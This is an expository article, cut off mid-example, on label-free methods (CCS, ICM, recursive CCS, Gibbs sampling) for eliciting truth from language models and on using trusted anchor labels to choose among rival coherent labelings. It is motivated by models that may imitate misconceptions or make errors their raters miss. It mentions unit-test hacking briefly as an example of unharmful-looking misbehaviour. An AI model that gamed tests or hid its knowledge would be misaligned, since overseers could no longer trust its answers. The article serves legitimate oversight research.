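# Choosing which examples to label when several coherent labelings fit the same data

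## Why label-free methods leave several answers standing

Unsupervised elicitation is a family of methods for getting true/false answers out of a language model without using any answers from people. The methods are based on the idea that a model that predicts text well has probably learned a lot about which statements are true. A researcher collects unlabeled statements and searches for a *labeling*, an assignment of true or false to every statement, that scores well on a test requiring no answer key. One such test checks whether a statement and its negation get opposite labels. A labeling that scores well is called a *coherent labeling*.

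Most sets of statements have more than one coherent labeling, and the researcher wants at most one of them. All of these labelings pass a coherence test, so the test can't identify the one the researcher wants, but a few answers from a trusted source about the right statements can.

People usually teach a model to judge truth by training it on examples they have labeled. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue that a model trained to imitate human writing may learn common misconceptions along with the facts, and that a model rewarded for answers that look good to people may learn to make errors its raters don't catch. They doubt that larger models alone would fix this, because the problem lies in the training objective.

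People are poor judges on some tasks. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tested one such task, which was to identify the blog post written by a man when given one by a man and one by a woman. Human annotators got about 60% right. A model trained on labels from a label-free method got about 80% right, roughly the same as when it was trained on correct labels.

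### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues built Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on one rule of logic, that the answer to a clear yes/no question can't be both yes and no. The method has five steps.

1. Write every question twice, once answered yes and once answered no: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions form a *contrast pair*, and exactly one of them is true.
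2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations, the long list of numbers that the network computes at the last word.
3. Normalize. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every yes version and the average "No" activation from every no version. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its final word.
4. Train a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output stands for the probability that this version is true.
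5. Answer each question by averaging the probe's output for the yes version with one minus its output for the no version. Anything above one half counts as yes.

Step 4 needs something to aim at, and there are no labels. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the yes version and p⁻ for its output on the no version. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

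The first term rewards consistency, meaning that the two probabilities should add up to one, but outputting 0.5 for everything is enough to minimize it. The second term rewards confidence, meaning that at least one of the two outputs should be close to zero, and outputting 0 for everything minimizes that. Adding the terms rules out both of these trivial solutions, because the loss is 0 + 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 + 0 for outputs of 0 and 0, and only 0 + 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1.

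Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly (with its outputs adjusted to give both answers equally often) and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried putting a series of absurd answers before the questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS held steady. They also found that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so it's unclear whether the model was imitating falsehoods or just did worse because the prompt was odd.

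It is less clear why CCS works. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) retrained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with one term of the loss removed. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone 60%. The consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation, therefore contributes less than the confidence term, which was added to prevent a degenerate solution. They explain that a probe gets extreme outputs most easily by lining up with a direction along which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore tends to find whatever varies most in the data, which is often truth when the contrast pairs are clean.

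Normalization doesn't change this. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, point out that normalization removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the yes/no wording, and that CCS then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge, though it may be something else.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), leaves the activations alone and uses the model's predictions. It gives every labeling a score:

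U = α · Σ log P(this label | its example and all the other labeled examples) − number of inconsistent pairs

The sum is *mutual predictability*. For each example in turn, the program puts all the other examples and their current labels into the prompt and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the remaining label. The total is high when the labels look as if they all follow from one concept that the model can pick up. But labels are also very predictable when every example is labeled true, so the second part subtracts a point for each pair of labels that breaks a simple rule. The rule for math problems is that two different answers can't both be right, and for comparisons it is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

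A few thousand examples have too many possible labelings to check, so ICM searches for one with a high score. It starts with a handful of random labels, usually eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, fixes any rule violations, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the run continues, which helps it recover from a bad start.

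Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rule forces a statement and its reverse to have opposite labels, which leaves four labelings. Two of them fit no single idea of harmlessness (one ranks honesty above lying but hacking tests above correct code), so their labels are hard to predict from one another. The other two are the sensible labeling and its exact reverse. According to Wen and colleagues, the sensible one wins because the model assigns "true" a higher probability than "false" for the statements that favor honesty and correct code.

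On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels reached 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite popular misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. CCS reached 67.0% and 63.0% on the same tasks. To show a limit of ICM, Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. The labels followed a definite rule, but not one the model would associate with good poetry.

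### The flip

Reversing the sign of any trained CCS probe's weights and constant changes every output p to 1 − p. The result is the *flip*, the labeling with true and false swapped everywhere. The consistency term is unchanged because (1 − p⁺) + (1 − p⁻) − 1 is the negative of the original quantity, p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and both have the same square. The confidence term is also unchanged whenever the two probabilities add up to one.

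When p⁺ and p⁻ don't sum exactly to 1, the original loss can differ slightly between a labeling and its flip. This difference is unrelated to which labeling is true. It arises because the confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which pulls all the outputs down slightly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so that a labeling and its flip always have the same loss.

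CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. Published accuracies are still well above 50% because researchers use the test labels afterward to choose the direction, meaning which group counts as true. Burns and colleagues score the test set in both directions and report the higher accuracy, so a probe that got 29% right would be reported as 71%. Farquhar and colleagues do much the same and call it truth-disambiguation, and Wen and colleagues follow the practice when they compare ICM with CCS. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) choose the direction that best ranks true statements above false ones.

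They all say openly that they score each probe both ways and keep the better score, which is a reasonable shortcut for comparing probes. But it brings in outside knowledge of the truth. An *anchor* is an example whose label comes from a trusted source outside the unsupervised method, and each of these scores in effect relies on one hidden anchor, a single yes-or-no fact that settles which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Somebody using CCS on questions without an answer key would have to supply that fact. Doing so takes little effort, but a single anchor can still orient the probe the wrong way. If a probe is right on 71% of questions when oriented correctly, one randomly drawn anchor has a 71% chance of orienting it correctly. Scoring both ways also slightly inflates the scores of bad probes. Guessing on a test of 400 questions would average about 52%, since the better of the two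 scores never falls below half.

Conjunctions can show which of the probe's two groups is the false one without using labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, one statement must be false, so "A and B" is also false, and the group it falls in is the false one. Burns and colleagues describe this as possible in principle if the model can evaluate conjunctions. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

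ICM is less exposed to the flip because the model reads the words "true" and "false" in the prompt and has learned what they mean, but its released code still left the flip as a possible answer. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, found that the code copied the pattern of agreement and disagreement among a question's answers from the correct labels, instead of applying the rule that two different answers can't both be right. For a question with four claims whose correct labels were true, true, false, true, the code allowed only two of the sixteen possible assignments, the correct one and its flip, which makes the problem close to trivial.

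Choi and colleagues removed the check, fixed a stray space in the prompt and ran ICM again with Llama 3.1 8B. ICM got 70% right on both TruthfulQA and the math task, compared with 59% and 53% for asking the model directly, so coherence still carries real information. It is harder to say how much the leak inflated the original figures, because Choi and colleagues used smaller batches and no fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues report that dropping the check on TruthfulQA made their results only moderately worse.

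### Rivals other than the flip

One or two anchors can rule out the flip, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss allows vastly more rivals. Given a trained probe and any labeling, however arbitrary, we can construct a new probe that produces that labeling with exactly the same loss. Where the trained probe already gives the labeling's answer, the new probe keeps the same outputs. Everywhere else, it replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. This applies the flip to one question at a time, which leaves each question's share of the (corrected) loss unchanged. With N questions, all 2ᴺ labelings therefore tie.

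The proof is about what the loss permits. Farquhar and colleagues note that a real probe may be unable to express most of these labelings, and that training may never find them. Which labeling training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimizer, and none of these is guaranteed to favor the truth. To test whether this matters in practice, they ran a series of experiments, training each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

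In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt. With ordinary prompts, probes on the model Chinchilla-70B accurately distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. With the extra word, their accuracy on this task fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes had instead learned to distinguish Banana from Shed perfectly.

Real datasets don't look like that, so the next experiment used a character named Alice instead. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, and the review itself had little effect on their predictions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") matched the word at the end of the prompt, which would also explain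 the result.

The third experiment rules out that explanation, because Alice never gives her opinion on the example being classified. The task was to say which of two topics a short text was about. In a few worked examples, Alice answers correctly unless the text is about a company, when she always answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes answered the company texts as Alice would and the other texts correctly. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

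This striking result did not hold for every method and model. Two simpler methods, one that clusters the activations and one that takes their main direction of variation, mostly stayed accurate on the company texts. CCS also mostly stayed accurate on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions.

The Banana/Shed and Alice examples show different problems. A *truth-like feature* is a pattern in the activations that satisfies the same consistency rules as truth, and by the proof above almost anything could qualify. An *imitation feature* is a truth-like feature that tracks what some person or group would say. Farquhar and colleagues expect imitation features to remain a problem even as the method improves. Predicting internet text requires keeping track of what different people believe, and a person's beliefs obey much the same logic as the truth does. Alice, for example, presumably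 rejects "A and B" whenever she rejects B, so the conjunction trick would identify which of her two labels means "true" but wouldn't rule out her labeling.

More recent tests haven't removed this concern. Canavan and colleagues compared a wide range of label-free methods, including a relative of ICM that needs less compute, on data with a competing feature. Adding a character who agrees with one of two math solutions lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation lowered most scores by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, presumably because those features are less salient to the model. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed because the methods are most useful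 where nobody has an answer key.

### Anchors and disputed examples

The topic experiment is small enough to show the effect an anchor can have. Suppose the remaining coherent labelings, the *candidates*, are the truth, Alice's answers and the flip of each. Each row below shows a text, a proposed topic and the label that each of the four candidates gives the proposal.

| Text and proposed topic | Truth | Alice | Flip of truth | Flip of Alice |
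|---|---|---|---|---|
| Album text, "album" | true | true | false | false |
| Animal text, "building" | false | false | true | true |
| Company text, "company" | true | false | false | true |
| Company text, "film" | false | true | true | false |

A trusted label for the album text rules out both flips, leaving Truth and Alice. Labeling the animal text next wouldn't help choose between them, because both give it the same label. Labeling either company text would.

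A *disputed example* is one that at least two of the remaining candidates label differently. An anchor removes the candidates that give its example the wrong label. If all the candidates give that example the same label, the anchor either keeps or removes all of them, so it doesn't help choose between them.

As long as every candidate labeling remains alongside its flip, the same labeling with every answer reversed, the candidates disagree on every example, so labeling any example helps somewhat. Once the flips are gone, the remaining candidates may agree on some examples, and labeling those doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues in effect stopped at this point deliberately by using only the texts that weren't about companies to set the direction of their probes. This removed the flips but kept the labeling that follows Alice's opinion, which allowed them to detect it.

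*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post by Canavan and colleagues, proposes finding candidate predictors on the hard questions without labels, then using labels on easy questions to select the truthful one. By the same reasoning, this should work against something like Banana/Shed, which will do no better than chance on easy arithmetic, but much less well against an imitation feature. An easy question is more or less by definition one that people get right, so "what is true" and "what a person would say" give it the same label.

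## Building the list of rival labelings

A researcher can only use anchors to choose between labelings that have already been found. A single run of CCS or ICM returns one labeling. Reversing its labels immediately gives the flip, but finding any other rival takes more work. The list should contain the labeling the researcher wants and be short enough to narrow down with a few anchors.

### Burns's four hypotheses

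Collin Burns, lead author on the CCS paper, argued in 2022 that the list could be very short. His argument is about a future language model, "GPT-n", that knows things no person knows, and rests on four hypotheses.

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Whether a statement is true, and whether a person would think it true, are useful for predicting text on almost any subject. Whether Bill Gates would think it true is rarely useful, unless the prompt asks about that.
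2. Researchers can find all of these features. After finding one with a method like CCS, they could search for another that also has a low loss but whose answers are uncorrelated with those of the first, and so on.
3. One of the features is whether the statement is actually true.
4. Researchers can pick out that feature without labels, for example by checking which feature gives confident answers to questions that no person can answer.

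A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so *b* bits can pick out one of 2ᵇ candidates. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits (two to eight candidates) would remain after the first three hypotheses, and thought that even ten bits (1,024 candidates) wouldn't be very different. Trusted labels could supply these bits if the confidence test failed. Each true/false label carries at most one bit, so a few well-chosen labels might be enough if few bits remain.

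The first hypothesis drew objections early on. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a reply to Burns, argues that truth-like information includes many belief systems besides the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues later produced a concrete case in which just introducing Alice in the prompt added a candidate labeling. Burns had allowed for prompts that ask about a particular person, but the case still shows that the number of rival labelings depends on the texts as well as the model. In a pool of political speeches, for example, the model may track each speaker's opinions.

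### Recursive CCS

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested the idea of listing candidate labelings. The method, *recursive CCS*, came from a suggestion by Nora Belrose.

1. Train a CCS probe in the usual way. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations.
2. Train another probe, but require its direction to be orthogonal to the first. Two directions are orthogonal if multiplying their weights entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. This has the same effect as deleting the first direction from the activations, so the new probe can't read what the first one read.
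3. Keep going, making each new direction orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

Roger ran 20 rounds on two models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with correct labels reached at least 90% accuracy. The later probes were nearly as accurate as the first. When each probe was trained on all the datasets together, accuracy on UnifiedQA fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second, and it declined only slightly over all 20 rounds.

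Roger concluded that at least 20 directions are good candidates for the model's beliefs, and that choosing between them takes at least 20 bits. Five bits would be enough to pick a single direction out of 20, but Roger had found in earlier experiments, which the post doesn't include, that combinations of these probes often have low loss and high accuracy too. If each direction can be either in or out of a combination, there are 2²⁰ combinations, and picking one takes 20 bits.

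### Different directions, same labels

Burns replied in the discussion under Roger's post that directions are equivalent for practical purposes if they sort the statements into roughly the same two groups. If the true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate them, and each plane corresponds to a probe.

Roger gave a simple example in the same discussion. Suppose every true statement has the activation (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that reads only the first number labels everything correctly, and so does a probe that reads only the second, although their directions are orthogonal. With 20 numbers there are 20 such probes, and any sum of them gives the same labels. Only two labelings remain, the truth and its flip, so one bit is missing, although counting directions would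 suggest 20.

In another experiment, Roger subtracted the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and removed the resulting direction from the data. Accuracy fell to about 50%, both for CCS and for probes trained on correct labels. Roger inferred that one direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS fails to find it. Burns took the result as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. Other readers suspected that the result reflects linear algebra more than it reflects language models, because artificial data with two separately informative dimensions behaves the same way.

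The deletion experiment can't rule out rival labelings that differ from the truth. A model could store the truth along one direction and Alice's opinion, unrelated to the truth, along another. Deleting the truth direction would then reduce accuracy to chance but leave Alice's labeling intact.

The accuracies are more informative. Two probes disagree on a yes/no question only when exactly one of them is wrong. Probes that are right on 92% and 91% of questions can therefore disagree on at most 8% + 9% = 17% of them, and possibly on as few as 1%. A labeling unrelated to the truth, such as Banana/Shed, would disagree with the truth on about half the questions. So Roger's most accurate probes are variations on one labeling, and 20 bits greatly overstates how different they are.

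This doesn't show that the list is as short as Burns hoped. People answer most ordinary benchmark questions correctly, so an imitation feature could also reach 91% accuracy and go undetected. Roger reported how accurate the probes were but not how often they agreed with one another, so the number of distinct labelings is unknown.

Anchors come from the pool, so they can separate only candidates that label the pool differently. Candidates that agree on the label of every example in the pool should therefore count as one, no matter how much their weights differ.

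Counting probes can give a far larger number than counting the labelings they produce. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that when there are fewer data points than dimensions, some directions are orthogonal to all the data. Adding such a direction to a probe changes its weights but none of its outputs on the data, so infinitely many probes produce the same labeling. For example, GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and 300 contrast pairs supply only 600 activations, which leaves at least 3,496 dimensions in which a probe can change without affecting those outputs.

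Probes that agree on the whole pool can still disagree on new questions, so the pool should include the questions the researcher eventually wants answered, even if nobody knows the answers. Burns made a similar point in reply to Roger, saying that because CCS needs no labels, its training data can include very hard questions.

Counting rival labelings by their labels also suggests that a better search would restrict the answers, as Burns's original proposal did, rather than the weights, as Recursive CCS does. The truth and "what a person would say" agree on most questions, so a search that required completely uncorrelated answers would miss one of them after finding the other. A search with a milder penalty for agreement could find both.

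### Restarts, principal components and random probes

The simplest way to look for rivals is to retrain CCS from different random starting values. In Farquhar and colleagues' topic experiment, this found both the truth and Alice's labeling. Retraining may find nothing new when one feature dominates. Roger trained CCS ten times on single datasets and found that, where the probes were accurate, their directions were roughly the same. Many of the similarities between directions were around 0.4 or higher, where 1 means identical and two random directions in so many dimensions would score close to 0.

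Principal component analysis produces many directions from one calculation. For each contrast pair, the activation of the no version is subtracted from that of the yes version. The first principal component is the direction along which these differences vary the most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation orthogonal to all earlier ones. Each component can serve as a probe that labels a pair yes when its difference points one way along the component and no when it points the other way.

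EleutherAI, an AI research group, explains why this favors directions that respect negation. Let A be the score that a direction gives to the yes version and B the score it gives to the no version. Then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The first component maximizes the left side, which is large when both scores vary a lot and when one tends to be high while the other is low, as when a consistent person scores a claim and its negation. The calculation doesn't fix a component's sign, so each component gives two opposite labelings. It also ranks components by how much the data varies along them, so the one that matches the truth may be some way down the list.

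Even untrained probes with random weights carry some information. Roger found that they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, using the better orientation of each probe. Burns doubted that this would hold for most models and datasets.

Canavan and colleagues tried the long-list approach with 128 or 256 candidates, using either random probes or principal components. They hoped at least one candidate would match the wanted concept even if the most prominent one didn't. They merged the candidates into a single weighted vote, which helped against some competing features but not reliably. The best result was on the political statements, where voting over principal components was the only method that tracked the statements' accuracy more closely than their political leaning.

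In a vote, many poor candidates can outweigh a good one. One voting rule gives more weight to probes that do well on easy questions with known answers, measured by the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe scoring 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe scoring 0.5. But if one probe out of 128 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the good one has only 30% of the total weight. Keeping the candidates separate preserves the good one until an anchor can identify it.

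All of these methods can also produce candidates that aren't coherent. A probe that outputs 0.4 for everything has a CCS loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2, the lowest possible for a constant answer. Roger found that some trained probes had a higher loss than this on questions outside their training set, often because they labeled both versions of a question true or both false. A loss below 0.2 on new questions is a reasonable requirement for adding a probe to the list, and it can also be used to decide when to stop recursive CCS. It shouldn't be an absolute rule, because many of Roger's overconfident probes still had high accuracy.

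### Sampling labelings in proportion to coherence

ICM searches over labelings directly, so restarting it should in principle produce a list, but most restarts may return the same labeling. When Wen and colleagues started ICM on TruthfulQA with initial labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately because later steps corrected the early labels. This correction helps in finding one accurate labeling but not in finding rivals. They also found that giving every example a random label at the start often trapped the search in a poor solution. Such starts might add variety to the list, though many of the resulting labelings would probably be incoherent.

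*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples labelings at random, drawing more coherent ones more often. It measures coherence by putting the examples in some order and adding up log₂ P(this label | the labels before it). ICM's score instead conditions each label on all the others, including later ones. If the order makes no difference to the model, which is only roughly true in practice, the sum is the log probability of the whole labeling.

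The aim is to draw each labeling with a probability proportional to 2 to the power β × coherence. The constant β controls how strongly the method favors coherence. At β = 1, one extra bit of coherence doubles a labeling's chance of appearing. At β = 2 it quadruples it. The method is an application of Gibbs sampling, a standard technique in statistics:

1. Start with any labeling of the pool.
2. Pick one example at random and erase its label.
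3. Put all the other examples and their current labels into the prompt, and read off the probabilities that the model assigns to "true" and "false" for the erased label.
4. Raise both probabilities to the power β and rescale them so that they add up to one. At β = 2, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06.
5. Draw the new label at random using these probabilities, then go back to step 2. Save the current labeling from time to time.

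ICM settles on one labeling, but the Gibbs sampler keeps moving between labelings. To see why it visits them in proportion to their target probabilities, we can compare two labelings that differ only in one example's label. The order of the examples doesn't matter, so we can put that one last. All the earlier terms in the two sums are then the same, so the ratio between the labelings' target probabilities equals the ratio between the two probabilities in step 4. Once labelings appear in their target proportions, the sampler therefore moves from the first labeling to the second as often as it moves back. Qiu and colleagues prove that the sampler approaches these proportions in the long run, as long as changing one label at a time can lead from any labeling to any other.

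A sampler can take a very long time to find the most coherent labeling. Qiu and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. The model assigns a 30% probability to mayo on both. It splits the other 70% equally between four combinations without mayo, which pair mustard or something else on burgers with ketchup or something else on fries. Mayo isn't the most popular answer to either question, but mayo on both is the most coherent pair of answers. A sampler that starts at mustard and ketchup and changes one answer at a time never reaches that pair, because the model gives mayo on one food zero probability when the other food has a different sauce.

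Suppose instead that each of the four mixed pairs, which have mayo on only one food, has a probability of 0.001. If the sampler is at mustard and ketchup and redraws the burger sauce, it now gets mayo about once in 350 tries at β = 1 and about once in 60,000 at β = 2. Raising β increases the share of the most coherent pair from 30% to 43% but makes that pair much harder to reach, which is why Qiu and colleagues recommend moderate values of β.

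Rival labelings of a large pool are probably separated in the same way. Turning a labeling of 100 statements into its flip means changing 100 labels one at a time, and the half-changed labelings along the way fit no single idea. One long run could therefore stay near one labeling and never reach its rivals. Several runs from very different starting points, with the flips added by hand, are safer.

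An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how strongly a run can settle on one point of view. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then resampled the answers for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "biochemical becoming". They describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. If labelings behave similarly, each run would give only one clean candidate, with a single point of view.

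The sampler also takes a lot of compute, since every step requires a new prompt containing nearly the whole pool. A lighter version keeps a random subset of the labels, uses it as the prompt and redraws all the others at once. With a small Llama model and 100 math questions per run, this version raised average accuracy from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds at the best setting. In early trials, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, inaccurate set. Drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt reduced this problem.

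### Merging duplicates

Once several methods have produced candidates, the researcher can compare the labels those candidates give. Suppose five probes label 1,000 texts from the topic experiment, half of which are about companies. The table shows how many texts each pair of probes disagrees on.

| | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Probe 4 | Probe 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 12 | 500 | 490 | 990 |
| Probe 2 | | 504 | 494 | 982 |
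| Probe 3 | | | 20 | 496 |
| Probe 4 | | | | 512 |

Probes 1 and 2 are near-duplicates, and so are probes 3 and 4. Probe 5 disagrees with probe 1 on 990 of the 1,000 texts, so its flip disagrees with probe 1 on only 10 and belongs with probes 1 and 2. The five probes therefore reduce to two labelings and their flips, and choosing among these four candidates takes two bits of information. The most coherent member of each group can represent it on the list.

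Without merging, the number of copies would distort the choice of anchors. If a search returns 19 versions of Alice's labeling and one of the truth, a text that separates Alice's labeling from the truth looks like a 19-to-1 split, while a text on which the 19 versions happen to differ may look like an even split. The number of copies mostly reflects how the search works. It is meaningful only with the Gibbs sampler, where the share of samples in a group estimates that group's probability under the model. This estimate is good only if the sampler has moved between the groups many times. Otherwise it mostly reflects where the runs started.

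Exact duplicates are always safe to merge, but near-duplicates may not be. The truth and a common misconception might differ on only 10 texts out of 1,000, fewer than the 12 that separate probes 1 and 2. A 2% cutoff would merge them and remove the rival that matters most. Reading the disputed texts before merging helps. If the texts have nothing in common and the probes' outputs on them are close to one half, the difference is probably noise. If the texts share a subject, or the probes give them opposite labels with high confidence, the candidates should stay separate.

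### When the wanted labeling is missing

A list without duplicates can still lack the labeling the researcher wants. Making the list longer helps only up to a point. A list of all 2ᴺ labelings of N examples is certain to contain the right one, but each trusted label removes only half of the list and leaves the rest evenly split on every unlabeled example, so the researcher would have to label the whole pool.

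A coherence test keeps the list short, but it can also exclude the true labeling. Qiu and colleagues expect most coherent but false labelings to contradict what the model learned from its training text, and so to score worse than the true one. They leave open whether this is always enough to identify the true labeling. But to get onto a list of candidates, the true labeling only has to score well enough, and anchors can then rule out its rivals.

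The search will miss some labelings however long it runs. For example, more restarts would be unlikely to find the sun rule from Wen and colleagues' poem experiment. But anyone who suspected the rule could write down its labels in minutes and add them to the list by hand. Researchers can do the same for rivals they want to rule out, such as labeling every statement by the speaker's political party.

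Anchors don't always reveal that the correct labeling is missing from the list. Suppose the list contains only Alice's labeling and its flip. A trusted label for the album text rules out the flip and leaves only Alice's labeling. No disputed examples remain, so a researcher who labels only disputed examples would stop and accept wrong labels for all the company texts. One more anchor, on a company text, would rule out Alice's labeling too, and the empty list would clearly show that more labelings are needed.

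In practice, the list almost never contains exactly the wanted labeling, because even the best candidate makes some mistakes. A probe that is right on 92% of questions has only a 43% chance of matching ten randomly drawn anchors, even if every anchor is correct. Discarding candidates at their first wrong label would therefore reject this probe 57% of the time.

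## Choosing the next example to label

Suppose for now that the wanted labeling is on the list and that every anchor is correct. Each anchor then removes the candidates that disagree with it. The researcher wants to get down to one candidate with as few anchors as possible, and the number needed depends on which examples the researcher labels.

### The version space

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) describes a program that learns a rule from labeled examples by keeping track of every rule that still fits them. These rules form the *version space*, and each new example removes the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell illustrated the idea with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy. The remaining candidates on a list of coherent labelings also form a version space.

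A researcher who has the version space can work out which candidates each possible label would remove before asking for any label. At a minimum, the researcher can skip examples on which all the candidates agree. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes a method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that does only this, going through the pool in order and requesting a label whenever two remaining candidates disagree.

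That method treats all disputed examples alike, although some are much more useful than others. Suppose 16 candidate rules remain. If 15 classify a statement as true and one classifies it as false, labeling the statement will most likely remove only one rule. If the rules split eight to eight, labeling it removes eight whatever the answer is. *Concept Learning*, a set of university lecture notes on version spaces, therefore recommends choosing an example that half of the remaining rules classify as positive and half as negative.

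### The halving rule

Sometimes no example splits the candidates exactly in half, and the researcher may consider some candidates more likely than others. The researcher can give each candidate a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and use equal weights to express no preference. For any example, let *q* be the total weight of the candidates that label it true. A "true" anchor removes a weight of 1 − *q*, and a "false" anchor removes *q*. There are three natural ways to measure how useful the label would be.

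- **Guaranteed removal.** Whatever the answer, the anchor removes a weight of at least min(q, 1 − q).
- **Average remainder.** If the weights are good estimates of how likely each candidate is to be the wanted one, the answer is "true" with probability q, which leaves a weight of q, and "false" with probability 1 − q, which leaves 1 − q. The average is q² + (1 − q)².
- **Information.** On average, the answer provides H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits. H is the *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is.

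| q | Guaranteed removal | Average remainder | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.88 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

All three are best at q = 1/2 and get steadily worse as q moves away from it, so they rank examples in the same order. They all lead to the *halving rule*, which is to label the example on which the remaining candidates split most evenly by weight.

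Rodler (2017), in *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures*, found that several measures researchers had proposed separately are equivalent when there are only two possible labels. These measures pick the example whose most likely label has the lowest probability, the one with the smallest gap between the two labels' probabilities, or the one with the highest entropy. All three pick the same example, so switching between them can't improve the choice of anchors.

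The weights matter more. Suppose there are 100 candidates and Alice's labeling has half the total weight. A statement on which Alice's labeling disagrees with the other 99 has q = 1/2, so the halving rule favors it. If the answer goes against Alice, 99 candidates remain. Risking that outcome is reasonable if Alice's labeling really had a 50% chance of being the wanted one, but not if its weight came from a quirk of the search. Rodler describes a compromise for cases where the weights may be unreliable. It sets a minimum number of candidates that the next answer must remove. Among the examples that come closest to this minimum without falling short, it picks the one that splits the weight most evenly. The minimum changes depending on how quickly earlier answers removed candidates.

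Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, studied the halving rule for equally weighted candidates as an algorithm with three steps:

1. For every example, subtract the number of candidates that say "false" from the number that say "true", and choose an example for which the result is closest to zero.
2. Get its label.
3. Remove the candidates that disagree with the label, and repeat until only one is left.

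The name comes from binary search, which finds a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle, discarding the half without the word, and repeating. Labelings have no such order, so there may be no example whose label rules out exactly half of them.

The algorithm looks only one label ahead. Planning the whole sequence of questions could do better, but finding the best plan is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the list grows. Nowak proved that under certain conditions, looking one label ahead comes within a constant factor of the fewest labels possible.

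### An example with ten statements

Suppose the pool contains ten statements and the search has found four labelings:

- T is the truth.
- H is what a typical human would say.
- P is what a well-informed spokesperson for a political party would say.
- L is what an ordinary party loyalist would say.

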